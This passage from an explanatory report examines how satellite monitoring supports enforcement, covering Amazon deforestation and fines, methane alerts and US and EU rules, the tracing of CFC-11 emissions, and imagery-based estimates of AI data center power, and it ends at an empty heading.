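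Fire could also have widened the gap between the Maryland map and PRODES, because the Maryland map may count burned forest as lost even where PRODES does not. An extreme drought occurred in 2010, one of the two years in which the Maryland map and the fire count both jumped. Fires could have raised both datasets without anyone trying to avoid detection, so the fire count supports the evasion theory less than it first appears to.

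The sizes of the clearings provide another test of the evasion theory. Within the forest that PRODES monitors, plots under 6.25 hectares rose from about 23% of the loss in 2004 to 53% in 2013, which fits the theory. But landowners trying to stay under that limit would want plots as close to it as possible, so the number just below 6.25 hectares should have risen most. The table shows how the number of clearings changed across the whole Amazon, including neighboring countries.

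| Size of clearing | Change in yearly number, 2001–2007 to 2008–2014 |
| --- | --- |
| Under 1 hectare | +31% |
| 1 to 6.25 hectares | +3% |
| 6.25 to 50 hectares | −25% |
| 50 to 100 hectares | −50% |
| Over 1,000 hectares | −73% |

Nearly all the growth was in plots under 1 hectare, which are of little use to a large rancher, and neither increase was statistically significant. Kalamandeen and colleagues found a similar shift to small plots in Bolivia, where enforcement was weaker. They still think evasion may explain part of the change in Brazil. INPE now maps clearings down to 1 hectare, so it could test this more precisely by checking whether unusually many are just under 6.25 hectares.

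*Forest loss maps from regional satellite monitoring systematically underestimate deforestation* (Milodowski, 2017) checked PRODES against 5-meter images of two sites. PRODES underestimated forest loss by 49% in Acre, where most clearings were smaller than 10 hectares, and by 15% in Rondônia, where people cleared large fields. The Maryland map was also too low, by 27% in Acre and 4% in Rondônia. The 5-meter images begin in 2009, so they can't show whether PRODES missed less clearing before officials used it for punishment.

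Some landowners probably avoided detection by PRODES, but differences between the datasets may explain much of the gap. Even if all 9,000 square kilometers were evasion, adding them would raise average clearing after 2008 from about 5,000 to 6,800 square kilometers a year. That would be 64% below the 2002–2008 average, compared with 74% below in the official data.

Richards and colleagues recommend separating measurement from punishment, because the more heavily a government punishes people based on one map, the less accurately that map measures total clearing. They also call for sharper monitoring that covers more types of forest. Complete separation would prevent officials from using the measurement map for enforcement, even though it is good evidence of who cleared the forest. Officials could instead keep using PRODES for enforcement and regularly check its totals against a map that they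 don't use to punish anyone.

### Fines that went unpaid

Between 2004 and 2018, federal agencies issued 84,300 fines and 43,600 embargoes for illegal clearing in the Amazon. But of about 43,900 registered properties that appear to have cleared forest illegally between 2009 and 2018, only 10% faced a formal notice or sanction. Inspectors concentrated on large clearings, so the share by area was higher, peaking at 45% in 2015.

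After an inspector issued a notice, the fine went through a long administrative process in which an official had to judge the case and the offender could appeal. Cases could expire after five years without action, and only about 17% ended in a paid fine. Since an offending property had a 10% chance of receiving a notice, roughly one in 60 would have paid. Under the deterrence formula, a fine would therefore have needed to be about 60 times the gain if it were the only penalty. Seizures and embargoes did not depend on payment, which helps explain how inspections still reduced clearing.

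In 2012 Congress also revised the Forest Code, the law behind most of these cases, and forgave 58% of the illegal clearing done before 2008. The revision suspended about 11,400 fines worth some $1.07 billion. Anyone who had paid promptly was worse off than a neighbor who had stalled, and people clearing forest after 2012 had reason to hope for another amnesty.

In 2019 the government added a conciliation hearing and centralized the judgment of cases. Two years later, officials had completed about 250 hearings, covering less than 2% of the notices issued in that time. Judgments and the resulting payments both fell by at least 85% compared with 2012 to 2018, and the share of cases ending in a paid fine dropped from 17% to 5%. If 10% of offending properties still received a notice, the owners of only one in 200 would have paid a fine.

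By 2021, IBAMA had a backlog of nearly 99,000 cases waiting for judgment, and better satellite images would only have added to it. The agency had 27 officials to decide cases in the first instance and one to hear final appeals.

### Satellites without enforcement, 2019 to 2022

Jair Bolsonaro became president in January 2019. When INPE's alerts showed clearing rising that year, he accused the agency of publishing false figures. In August the government dismissed its director, Ricardo Galvão, who had defended the data. But INPE kept running DETER and PRODES and publishing the results.

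Enforcement weakened sharply in 2019 and 2020. Compared with 2012 to 2018, embargoes fell by 59% and seizures by 55%. Fines for illegal clearing dropped from about 4,600 a year to 2,600, mainly in the ten municipalities with the most deforestation. DETER had the most clearing to detect there, so a lack of information is unlikely to explain the drop.

A shortage of money doesn't explain it either. The government put the armed forces in charge of field operations, and average yearly spending rose from $21 million to $67 million. The cost of each embargo rose from about $11,000 to $120,000. But IBAMA was short of trained people. The number of field inspectors fell from 1,311 in 2010 to 691 in 2020, and political appointees had replaced many of the experienced officials who led operations.

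Clearing reached about 13,000 square kilometers in the year to July 2021, the most in over a decade. It totaled more than 45,000 square kilometers over Bolsonaro's four years, as Sá Pessoa (2026) reports in *Brazil says Amazon deforestation fell to the lowest level since 1988*.

This is the closest thing in the record to a test of satellite monitoring without enforcement. Ferreira found that the alerts were improving, so clearing should have fallen if the prospect of detection had been enough to deter people.

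It is hard to say how much of the increase in clearing came from weaker penalties. Clearing had already been rising since 2012, and farm prices changed too. Bolsonaro's attacks on what he called an "industry of fines" may have encouraged people to clear land however many inspectors were in the field. Some enforcement also continued, and clearing might have risen further without it. But these complications give little support to the idea that satellites deter clearing by themselves.

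### The recovery from 2023

Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva returned to the presidency in January 2023 and revived the anti-deforestation plan that his first government had launched in 2004. In the first months of 2023, IBAMA issued more than twice as many notices and sanctions in the Amazon as in the same period of an average year under Bolsonaro, and the area under DETER alerts fell 43% from 2022.

The official deforestation rate had fallen to 6,518 square kilometers by 2024. INPE's *Estimativa de desmatamento na Amazônia Legal para 2026 é de 3.335 km²* (2026) estimates it at 3,335 for the year to July 2026, about 27% below the previous record low, set in 2012. DETER, which uses different images, also recorded its lowest total, 2,874 square kilometers, according to slides by INPE scientist Almeida (2026).

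#### Did the sensors change the result?

Better sensors are unlikely to explain the fall, because they should find more clearing. Since 2024, INPE has combined optical images with radar, which left no land hidden by cloud in the areas it analyzed, according to its *Estimativa de desmatamento na Amazônia Legal para 2025 é de 5.796 km2* (2025). INPE took all its 2025 images within 48 days, down from an average spread of about 170 days from 2008 to 2024, so the yearly totals are now easier to compare.

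INPE bases its first estimates on part of the map. In 2025 it analyzed 282 of the region's 516 image tiles, chosen to include the places with the most clearing and alerts. Those tiles had contained 95% of the previous year's clearing. INPE's *Brasil alcança menores taxas de desmatamento da série histórica* (2026) gives the latest fall in clearing as 41.8%, which implies that completing the 2025 map changed that year's estimate by only about 1%.

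Other measures also show a decline, although a smaller one for 2025. *Relatório Anual do Desmatamento no Brasil* (2026) found that clearing across Brazil fell by more than 20% that year. The report comes from MapBiomas, a network of universities, nonprofits and technology companies that uses high-resolution images to check deforestation alerts. A bulletin from Censipam, a federal agency that monitors the Amazon, reports that clearing of primary forest fell by 10% in 2025. Neither source covers the sharp drop in the first half of 2026.

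The official PRODES rate still leaves out regrown forest, which accounted for 14% of the clear-cutting that Censipam measured in the Amazon states in the first three months of 2026. It also leaves out damage from fire, logging and drought. Sá Pessoa reports that this damage affects about 40% of the Amazon and has outpaced clear-cutting in recent years. The 2026 record therefore applies only to clear-cutting of primary forest.

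Some clearing may also have moved to the Cerrado, Brazil's savanna. Clearing there rose to about 11,000 square kilometers in the year to July 2023, the highest in the ten years on Almeida's slides, just as clearing in the Amazon was beginning to fall. But clearing in the Cerrado then fell too, by 23.8% in the latest year alone, so displacement there can't explain most of the drop in the Amazon.

#### How much was enforcement?

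The Brazilian government (2025) credits its increase in inspections for the fall in clearing. Márcio Astrini, who heads a network of environmental groups, gives a similar explanation in Sá Pessoa's article. The timing supports them, because clearing rose when sanctions declined and fell once they returned. Weak demand for farm products is a poor alternative explanation, since Astrini says Brazilian agriculture was setting production and export records.

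But the government changed many things at once. For example, it offered extra money to municipalities that reduced forest loss, and subsidized credit for sustainable businesses. Mongabay's *Amazon deforestation on pace to be the lowest on record, says Brazil* (2026) reports that, according to Environment Minister Marina Silva, 70 of the 81 municipalities with the most deforestation had joined a federal program to curb it. These accounts do not separate the effect of enforcement from the rest, which was the aim of the cloud study for earlier years. Enforcement was probably a large part of the recovery, but there is no good basis for estimating its share.

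IBAMA increasingly uses satellite images and property records to impose embargoes remotely, without first sending a team. This helps with the shortage of inspectors, but IBAMA can't seize tractors remotely, and some owners ignore embargoes. The government bulletin for 2025 lists municipalities where people cleared land that IBAMA had already embargoed, with Lábrea, in the state of Amazonas, at the top.

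### The 2026 election and Congress

Voters nearly changed the government again in the runoff on October 25, 2026. Lula won 51.79% of the vote against 48.21% for Flávio Bolsonaro, the former president's son, according to Xinhua's *Lula declares victory in Brazil's presidential runoff; Flavio Bolsonaro refuses to concede* (2026). Flávio Bolsonaro called for the election to be annulled. During the campaign he had promised to end illegal deforestation by 2029 but gave no detailed plan for protecting the Amazon, and conservation experts warned that his victory could reverse the policies against clearing.

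Fires had been near historic lows but tripled after the first round of voting on October 4. The authorities were investigating whether people had set some of them for political reasons, which satellites can't establish even though they can locate the fires.

Lula's new term begins in January 2027, with a conservative Congress that is considering changes to the penalties. Senado Notícias' *Vai à Câmara projeto que facilita desembargo de área com infração ambiental* (2026) reports that on September 2, 2026, the Senate passed a bill that would make it easier to lift embargoes on rural land, and sent it to the lower house. The bill could weaken one of the few sanctions that work without collecting any money.

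A Senate committee also approved a bill to let offenders convert fines into conservation work or payments to an environmental fund, at a discount of up to 50%, according to Senado Notícias' *Conversão de multa ambiental em ações de prevenção vai à Câmara* (2026). This could weaken or strengthen deterrence, depending on how many offenders pay. If 17% of cases would otherwise end in payment, halving the fine raises the average amount offenders pay only if more than 34% of cases then end in payment.

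## Tracking emissions from the air and from space, 2008 to 2026

Wind disperses a methane plume within hours of the leak stopping, whereas a forest clearing stays visible for years. A satellite may get only one clear image of the plume, and the leak may be over before anyone calls the company responsible. Governments and companies have answered only 13% of the United Nations' satellite-based methane alerts, according to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP 2026). By contrast, emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas that destroys ozone, fell soon after scientists used instruments on the ground to trace them to eastern China.

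### From absorbed light to an emission rate

Methane absorbs reflected sunlight at infrared wavelengths near 1.65 and 2.3 micrometers. Software compares brightness at these wavelengths with brightness at nearby ones that methane barely absorbs, and calculates how much methane lies above each square meter of ground, normally about 11 grams. A leak shows up as a patch with more than that, stretching downwind from its source.

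This gives the mass of methane in the plume, but regulators want to know how much is escaping each hour. For that, analysts need to know how quickly the wind carries the gas away. A common method uses this formula:

emission rate = excess mass × wind speed ÷ plume length

Suppose a plume covers 400 pixels, each 30 meters on a side, and contains an average of 0.5 grams of extra methane per square meter. Its area is 360,000 square meters, so it holds 180 kilograms of extra methane. Analysts often use the square root of the area as the plume's length, which here is 600 meters. A wind of 3 meters per second takes 200 seconds to cross that distance, so the source must be replacing 180 kilograms every 200 seconds, or about 3.2 metric tons an hour.

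Wind is often the largest source of error, because few leaking sites have an instrument to measure it and analysts rely on weather models instead. If the wind in this example was really 4.5 meters per second, the leak was 50% larger than estimated. The method also works poorly over dark surfaces such as the sea, which reflect little light back to the satellite.

### Mapping a region or finding a leak

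Some satellites map methane across whole regions, and others detect individual leaks. TROPOMI, an instrument on a European satellite launched in 2017, covers almost the whole world every day, but each of its pixels is larger than most oil facilities. GHGSat's satellites and Tanager-1 can trace a plume to a particular piece of equipment if their operators know roughly where to point them.

| Satellite or instrument | Pixel size | Coverage | Smallest leak it can usually find, per hour |
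| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TROPOMI | 5.5 by 7 kilometers | Nearly global, daily | About 8 metric tons |
| Sentinel-2 | 20 meters | All land, about every 5 days | 1 to 3 metric tons, over bright, even ground |
| MethaneSAT (2024–2025) | 100 by 400 meters | Chosen areas about 200 kilometers wide | About 500 kilograms |
| GHGSat | 25 meters | Chosen sites about 12 kilometers wide | About 100 kilograms |
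| Tanager-1 | 30 meters | Chosen sites about 18 kilometers wide | 64 to 126 kilograms (predicted) |

A regional map can also measure leaks that are too small to see individually, because their gas adds to the total. Scientists start with a guess at the region's emissions, use a model of the winds to predict where the methane would go, and adjust the guess until the prediction matches the map. This gives an estimate for a whole oil field or country but doesn't identify the facilities responsible.

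These regional totals matter because small leaks add up. James Williams and colleagues estimated in 2025 that facilities emitting less than 100 kilograms an hour produce about 70% of the methane from onshore oil and gas in the United States. Even if GHGSat's satellites could observe every American site continuously, they would miss most of those emissions. They would probably detect a larger share in places with a few enormous leaks, such as Turkmenistan.

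The Environmental Defense Fund, an American environmental group, built MethaneSAT to measure an oil field's total emissions and locate its larger leaks at the same time. It launched the satellite in March 2024 and lost contact with it on June 20, 2025.

Other satellites have filled part of the gap. Japan launched GOSAT-GW nine days after the failure, and it can map selected areas with pixels 1 to 3 kilometers wide. Europe launched a successor to TROPOMI that August. Reuters' *Super-warming methane gas is being tackled too slowly* (2025) reported that UNEP was combining data from more than 17 satellites to detect individual leaks. UNEP plans to add data from Carbon Mapper, the nonprofit behind Tanager-1's methane measurements. MethaneSAT's loss mainly reduced the ability to check the total emissions that an oil field's operators report, since GOSAT-GW's pixels are much larger than MethaneSAT's.

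### Estimating emissions from visible activity

Carbon dioxide is harder to measure at its source than methane, because the air already contains about 200 times as many molecules of it. Even a large power plant typically raises the amount of carbon dioxide over the area covered by one satellite pixel by only around 1%. Climate TRACE, a coalition of nonprofits, companies and universities that former US Vice President Al Gore helped found, therefore estimates many emissions from signs of activity.

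To estimate emissions from power plants, Climate TRACE trains software on satellite images of plants whose hourly output is public, mostly in rich countries. The software learns to tell running plants from idle ones by the vapor rising from their cooling towers and smokestacks. Climate TRACE then applies it to plants that don't publish their hourly output. It uses many images taken over a year to estimate how many hours each plant ran, then multiplies that by the plant's capacity and its emissions per unit of electricity to estimate its yearly emissions.

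For example, a 1,000-megawatt coal plant that emits 0.95 metric tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour and runs at 60% of capacity emits about 5 million metric tons a year. If the software estimates capacity use at 70%, the emissions estimate rises to 5.8 million. An error in the plant's assumed efficiency would also skew the estimate, and more images would not correct it.

The method also needs a visible sign that a plant is running, but a plant cooled with seawater may have no cooling tower, and modern smokestacks may give off little visible vapor. In 2024, Kevin Gurney and colleagues compared Climate TRACE's power plant data with other US emissions data. They found that the estimates based on satellite images agreed fairly well with the other data but covered only a small share of plants. For most of the others, Climate TRACE had assumed an average operating rate, which can be badly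 wrong for a particular plant.

These estimates are therefore more useful for comparing countries or choosing where to look than for accusing a plant's owner of breaking a limit. The owner could reply that the software had no readings from the plant's meters. Estimates of data centers' power use based on their visible equipment have a similar weakness.

### Checking what polluters report

Sulfur dioxide is easier to see from space because clean air contains very little of it. In July 2014 China tightened its sulfur dioxide limits for existing coal power plants. The limit was generally 200 milligrams per cubic meter of exhaust, but 50 in "key regions," which included the areas around Beijing and Shanghai. Plants had to report readings from monitors in their smokestacks, so a plant that couldn't meet the limit had a reason to falsify its readings.

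*Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Valerie Karplus, Shuang Zhang and Douglas Almond, 2018) compared SO2 readings from about 250 plants with a NASA satellite's measurements over the same places. The plants' reported concentrations fell by an average of 13.9% after the deadline for meeting the tighter standards. The satellite data showed a similar fall where the limit was looser. In the key regions, where the limit was tighter, plants reported especially large reductions, but the satellite data showed no matching fall.

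This pattern suggests that some plants facing the strictest limit misreported their emissions. It doesn't prove that any particular plant did, because each satellite pixel covered at least 13 by 24 kilometers and also included gas from steel mills, factories and homes. A plant could also have cut the concentration in its exhaust while running for more hours. But these explanations would have to apply much more strongly in the key regions than elsewhere to account for the pattern.

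Polluters can also change what they do while a monitor is running, without tampering with it. Under the US Clean Air Act, many fine-particle monitors sample the air only once every six days, on a schedule that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Eric Zou (2021) used satellite measurements from 2001 to 2013 to examine pollution on the other five days.

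The six-day schedule made this an unusually good test. Traffic and factory work follow a seven-day week, so monitoring falls on a different day of the week each time, and the weather has no six-day cycle either. If no one had responded to the monitors, monitored and unmonitored days should have been equally clean on average. Zou found that the air over monitored areas was about 1.6% dirtier on unmonitored days. The gap did not appear around monitors that ran every day, and it disappeared where six-day monitors had closed.

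With an average gap of 1.6%, the official figures understated pollution by only about 1.3%, because one day in six was measured correctly. But the gap was larger when a city was at risk of violating the standard, which is when accurate measurement matters most. Local governments may have helped create the gap, since they were about 10% more likely to issue air-quality warnings, which ask people and businesses to pollute less, on days when the monitors were running.

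In both studies, the satellite data were too coarse to prove that any particular party had cheated, but they were independent of the people with a reason to cheat. Averaging the data over hundreds of places revealed a pattern that no single reading could show.

#### Flares behind walls

Oil companies often burn unwanted gas in open flames called flares. Satellites count flares at night by their heat, and the World Bank uses these counts to track progress toward its goal of ending routine flaring by 2030. The Guardian reported in 2024 that oil and gas companies in several countries had installed enclosed flares, which burn the gas inside a tall metal cylinder. The cylinder hides the flame, so these satellites may record less flaring even when a company is burning as much gas as before.

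A company may have reasons other than evasion to enclose a flare. An enclosed flare produces less light and noise for neighbors and can burn gas more completely, and Colorado requires them for some equipment. So an enclosed flare is weaker evidence of evasion than the small clearings in Brazil, where landowners gained little else from splitting up their plots. But enclosing a flare has the same effect on the count whatever the motive.

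Hiding the flame matters because flares don't destroy all the methane. Companies and governments usually assume that a flare destroys 98% of it, but Genevieve Plant and colleagues measured flares from aircraft over three American oil regions and estimated in 2022 that the average was about 91%, partly because some flares had gone out. A flare that receives 1,000 kilograms of methane an hour would release 20 kilograms if it destroyed 98% and about 90 if it destroyed 91%. Most methane satellites would miss either amount. If the flare went out completely, GHGSat or Tanager-1 could detect the full 1,000 kilograms, but only if one of them was observing the site at the time.

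### Tracing CFC-11 to eastern China

CFC-11 was once widely used to make insulating foam and refrigerators. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, required countries to end production by 2010. Old foam and appliances still leak the gas, so emissions should have declined slowly rather than stopped at once.

Ground stations in remote places measure how much CFC-11 is in the air. Sunlight in the upper atmosphere destroys about 2% of it a year, so if the total falls more slowly than that, scientists can calculate how much is being emitted. In 2018 Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and colleagues reported that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 metric tons, or 25%, since 2012. Leaks from old products could not easily explain the rise, and governments were reporting almost no production, so someone was probably making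 the gas illegally.

Measurements from the remote stations showed that emissions had risen and that the source was probably in eastern Asia, but not exactly where. Stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma were close enough to record spikes when the wind blew from the source. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used weather models to trace the air backward. They found that emissions from eastern China had increased by about 7,000 metric tons a year, mainly in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global rise. There were too few stations elsewhere to locate the rest.

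In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a nonprofit, reported that 18 foam companies in ten Chinese provinces had admitted to its investigators that they used CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. The Chinese government disputed that illegal production was large enough to explain the global rise in emissions. But it inspected foam makers across the country, shut down illegal CFC-11 producers and tightened its control of the main raw material.

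Global emissions fell by about 18,000 metric tons, or 26%, between 2018 and 2019, returning to roughly their 2008–2012 level. Emissions from eastern China also returned to about their earlier level, and the stations that had recorded the rise also recorded the fall. The whole process took about six years. Most of that time passed before anyone published the evidence, and the correction then took a year or two.

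Several things made this easier than most arms control cases. Production was already illegal everywhere, so nobody had to argue about whether a rise of this size was allowed. The stations did not depend on Chinese permission or on the producers' own figures. Foam makers could switch to legal chemicals at a modest cost. The Chinese government had also accepted money from the treaty's fund to close its CFC industry, so continued production embarrassed it. Most importantly, the violators seem to have been private companies that the government could shut down and had little reason to protect. At Krasnoyarsk, the Soviet government was itself the violator, and it took six years to admit the violation after being publicly accused.

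### From a methane alert to a repair

UNEP launched its Methane Alert and Response System, or MARS, in 2023. Coarse satellite maps help show where methane is unusually high, and sharper images help locate the facility responsible. The system uses AI to search the images for plumes, as UNRIC's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026) explains, and specialists check the results. UNEP then alerts the government and, if it can identify the operator, the company. Recipients are supposed to investigate, report their findings and fix the leak. Analysts can check a claimed repair by looking for plumes in later images, though leaks below the satellite's detection threshold won't show up.

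UNEP counts an alert as answered if someone investigates it and sends information back. A company can therefore answer without repairing anything.

| Date of report | Alerts sent | Share answered | Confirmed fixes since launch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | 3,500 | 12% | 25, in 10 countries |
| June 2026 | More than 5,000 | 13% | More than 40, in 10 countries |
| November 2026 | No new figure | No new figure | 46, in 13 countries |

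The figure of 25 fixes comes from S&P Global, and the latest figure comes from Sustainability Online's *Action to address methane emissions continues to accelerate* (2026). The five newest fixes were in Canada, Iraq, Kazakhstan and Mexico. Only 1% of alerts had received a response a year before the October 2025 report, so the response rate rose quickly and then almost stopped rising. Confirmed fixes kept increasing, perhaps because repairs take months and some followed alerts that companies had answered earlier.

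The 46 fixes equal under 1% of the 5,000 alerts, but this figure understates the share of leaks fixed because satellites may detect the same leak many times, and one repair can then resolve several alerts. Some leaks also stop without a confirmed repair.

The leaks that were repaired were large. UNEP's annual report for 2025 counts at least 19, which had together released 1,200 metric tons of methane a day. They averaged 2.6 metric tons an hour each, about 26 times GHGSat's threshold. In Algeria, an alert led to the repair of a leak that had lasted for decades and had the same near-term effect on the climate as half a million cars. The Algerian case suggests that a leak can last that long because nobody has measured it or asked about it, and not always because it is expensive or difficult to fix.

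### Why most alerts went unanswered

UNEP can't make anyone reply to a MARS alert. It can publish what it finds, but it can't fine a company, enter a site or shut a valve. A company that ignores an alert may face nothing worse than an entry in a public database, whereas in Brazil an alert could lead to an armed team seizing a rancher's tractors.

Delays in detection also matter. UN News' *Satellites can now spot methane leaks in real time* (2026) says that satellites can find major leaks within days. This is fast enough for a broken well that leaks for years, but a release during maintenance may last only a few hours. By the time an engineer reads the alert, the release may be over, and the engineer may see no reason to reply.

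Some governments also lack staff who can act on an alert, which requires understanding the image, identifying the site's operator and having the authority to send a crew. UNEP's plans for improving the response rate include training officials to interpret alerts and giving extra help to national oil companies, which suggests that it considers this shortage an obstacle. But UNEP's director, Inger Andersen, also says that inaction is "a choice" rather than an oversight when satellite data are available.

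The differences between countries give some support to both explanations. Ten countries have reached a response rate of 80%. If they answered at least 80% of their alerts while the worldwide rate was 13%, they received at most about 16% of all alerts (0.13 ÷ 0.80), so most alerts went to countries that rarely answered. The ten show that a high response rate is possible, but a country with a few alerts and one state oil company has an easier job than one with hundreds of alerts and many private operators.

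The gap remains even though UNEP says many large leaks need only simple fixes at little or no cost. A company can still lose money on a repair if it has no pipeline to carry the saved gas to a buyer, and even a free repair takes attention from managers who face no penalty for ignoring it.

With funding from Bloomberg Philanthropies, UNEP now aims to raise the worldwide response rate to 80% by 2030. UN News describes the goal as investigating and fixing 80% of major leaks, but UNEP itself asks only for the causes to be investigated and "put on a path to mitigation." A country could reach 80% by answering emails promptly without fixing the leaks, so the number of confirmed repairs is a better measure of success.

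### The US super-emitter program

In 2024 the United States adopted a rule that would have required companies to respond to reports of large leaks. Under its Super Emitter Program, outside groups certified by EPA could use satellites, aircraft or other remote sensors to report leaks of at least 100 kilograms an hour. After EPA checked a report and passed it on, the operator would have five days to begin an investigation and 15 days to report the result. Certification was meant to screen out unreliable reports, and the best satellites could detect leaks at the threshold.

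EPA began to set up the program but changed course after President Trump returned to office in 2025. EPA's *Oil and Natural Gas Sector Climate Review* (2025), a final rule published that December, confirmed a delay until January 22, 2027, citing "unanticipated difficulties and concerns." One commenter objected that EPA had given no data showing the program to be unworkable. EPA replied that it had learned from trying to run the program. It also said that it couldn't estimate the delay's effect on emissions because it lacked data on the leaks, but the program would have collected some of those data.

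On October 27, 2026, EPA proposed to abolish the program. Earlier that month EPA (2026) had called it ineffective and unnecessary under the Clean Air Act, and said that it raised serious legal concerns. EPA also said in its fact sheet on the proposal that operators already get timely information about large leaks in other ways. In 2025 it had pointed out that anyone can voluntarily send it information about a leak, but such a report would not start the program's five-day clock, and the repeal would remove the operator's duty to respond.

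The repeal is not final, so the program still exists in law, although it isn't operating. EPA held a public hearing on November 16 and 17 and is accepting comments until December 16, according to EPA's *2026 Actions to Reduce Burden on the Oil and Natural Gas Industry*. Congress also postponed a fee on excess methane emissions until 2034, which removed a second reason for companies to look for leaks.

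The program never operated fully, so nobody knows whether a legal deadline would have produced more repairs than MARS. But its history shows that a government can stop using satellite evidence while the satellites keep working, as Brazil's government did after 2018.

### The EU's rules for imported fuel

The European Union cannot send inspectors to a gas field in Algeria or Texas, but it can set conditions on the fuel it buys. Its methane regulation, as adopted in 2024, phases in three requirements for companies that import oil, gas or coal:

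- From January 2027, fuel bought under contracts signed or renewed since August 2024 must come from producers whose monitoring and reporting are equivalent to the EU's. For older contracts, importers must make reasonable efforts to achieve this.
- From August 2028, importers must report the methane intensity of production, meaning how much methane escapes for each unit of fuel.
- From August 2030, the intensity must be below a maximum that the European Commission is to set.

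National penalties must allow fines of up to 20% of a company's yearly turnover. The threat of losing European customers may matter more to a gas exporter than an alert from UNEP. But the rules have no enforcement record yet, and exporters have lobbied hard against them. The US government asked for US gas to be exempt, and in December 2025 the Commission outlined easier ways to prove compliance, including certificates from independent verifiers.

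European buyers often can't tell which wells supplied a cargo of American gas, because gas from thousands of wells mixes in pipelines before it reaches an export terminal. The UN considers emissions from more than half of world oil and gas production not properly measured, according to RTL Lëtzebuerg's *Méi schiedlech wéi Kuelendioxid* (2026). UNEP runs a voluntary reporting partnership. The EU rules accept its highest level as a way to show equivalent monitoring, if an independent verifier checks the data. EcoPortal's *El PNUMA anuncia en la COP31 el bloqueo de 46 grandes fuentes* (2026) reports that the partnership's 164 companies account for about 43% of world production, and that about a third of world production is on course for its "gold standard," which requires real measurements.

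Satellites can check only part of what these companies report. Suppose a field produces 10 million metric tons of gas a year and its operator reports losing 0.2%, or about 2.3 metric tons an hour. If 100 sites share the loss equally, each emits 23 kilograms an hour, below the threshold of every satellite in the table above. Even if the real loss were four times as high, each site would still emit less than 100 kilograms an hour. A regional map might reveal the excess, if it were precise enough and no other field or landfill lay nearby. Otherwise the EU would have to rely on instruments at the sites and on the verifiers who inspect them.

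## What satellite images show about AI data centers, 2023 to 2026

Most of the cooling equipment at a large AI data center stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI uses these images to estimate how much power a site can use, and from that how many chips it can run. Like Climate TRACE's estimates for power plants, these estimates can't replace meter readings. Researchers have tested the approach at dozens of sites, but apparently never at one whose owner was trying to hide it.

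### The visible parts of a large site

The main buildings, called data halls, hold the chips. They are usually the largest buildings on the site and have flat, pale roofs, so from above they look much like warehouses. Power and cooling equipment distinguishes a data hall from a warehouse, which has truck bays along its edges.

Air-cooled chillers work like refrigerators and have many small fans that blow air over a coil of refrigerant. Cooling towers release heat by evaporating water and have a few much larger fans. Some sites use chillers that pass their heat to water instead of air. These chillers are usually indoors, but their cooling towers are visible.

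The table combines descriptions from the Federation of American Scientists and Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the group finds and measures data centers.

| Part | Appearance from above | Resolution needed | What can mislead an analyst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data hall | Large building with a flat, pale roof | 10 meters to notice, 50 centimeters to identify | Warehouses look similar |
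| Substation | Gray lot with steel frames and boxy transformers | 50 centimeters | It may be indoors or serve a neighbor |
| Gas turbines | Rows of large units with round exhaust stacks | 50 centimeters | The power plant may be somewhere else |
| Backup generators | Rows of narrow boxes without fans | 50 centimeters | They can resemble chillers |
| Cooling towers | Blocks with a few large, round fans | 50 centimeters | Other cooling machines also have large fans |
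| Air-cooled chillers | Long boxes with many small fans | Finer than 30 centimeters to count the fans | Coarser images blur the fans |

Epoch AI identifies data centers by looking for cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation together, since a factory or warehouse may have one of these but rarely has all three. The pattern varies by country. For example, substations in China and the United Arab Emirates are often inside buildings.

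Construction is easier to follow than operation. The Federation of American Scientists divides construction into eight stages: clearing the site, laying out the halls, building the foundations, putting up the steel frame, roofing, cladding, installing the cooling and power equipment, and final testing. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, with 10-meter pixels, are sharp enough to show cleared land and new buildings. Before the roof goes on, a sharper image may also show how the floor is laid out for rows of computer racks, so analysts can learn more about the inside of a hall from an old image than from a new one.

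Most data centers take 18 to 30 months to build. Sentinel-2 passes over a site about every five days, or roughly 110 times in 18 months. Even if clouds spoiled three-quarters of the images, about 27 would remain. Slow construction also helped Corona monitor Soviet missile complexes, which took at least 18 months to build.

### The steel frame at Ajman

In October 2024 Khazna, the largest builder of data centers in the Middle East and North Africa, announced a planned site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with 20 data halls of 5 megawatts each. The Federation of American Scientists compared the company's announcements with public satellite images taken between May 2024 and November 2025.

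The first announcement was accurate. Khazna said on October 15, 2024, that it had broken ground, and a Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows the outline of the site and a dark line across it. A sharper image from November shows that the line was the beginning of a road.

On April 21, 2025, Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete, but the steel frame seems to have been close to complete only in late August. An image from April 3 shows bare ground where part of the foundation would go, so the builders had 18 days to finish the foundation and put up the steel. Images from May 28 and June 10 are stronger evidence against the claim, because they show workers still covering the foundation with what look like concrete slabs.

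According to the study, Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures." An agreement could reduce such disputes by defining milestones that are visible in satellite images, such as a finished roof over every hall. SALT II similarly required visible differences between Soviet tankers and bombers.

The images also cast doubt on Khazna's original schedule, which had the site operating by the third quarter of 2025. The foundation was still unfinished in April, which made that date very unlikely. In its April announcement, the company gave December 2026 as the completion date for the first phase. Khazna's optimistic schedule broke no rule, so the Ajman case tests monitoring but not enforcement.

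### From cooling equipment to power

Epoch AI starts by identifying the type of cooling and counting the units. It then measures features such as the number and diameter of the fans. A statistical model, based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, converts these into the amount of heat each unit can remove. Two formulas give the site's power:

computing power supply = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

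total power = computing power supply × facility overhead

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from sources other than computing equipment, such as lighting. The facility overhead adds the electricity used by the rest of the site, including the cooling system. Epoch AI normally sets the facility overhead at 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others.

One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimates their combined cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. This is within 1% of the roughly 212 megawatts calculated from the water flow listed in a permit. Assuming a cooling overhead of 1.1 for this example, the building can supply about 191 megawatts to its computing equipment and needs about 230 megawatts in total.

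#### How large the errors are

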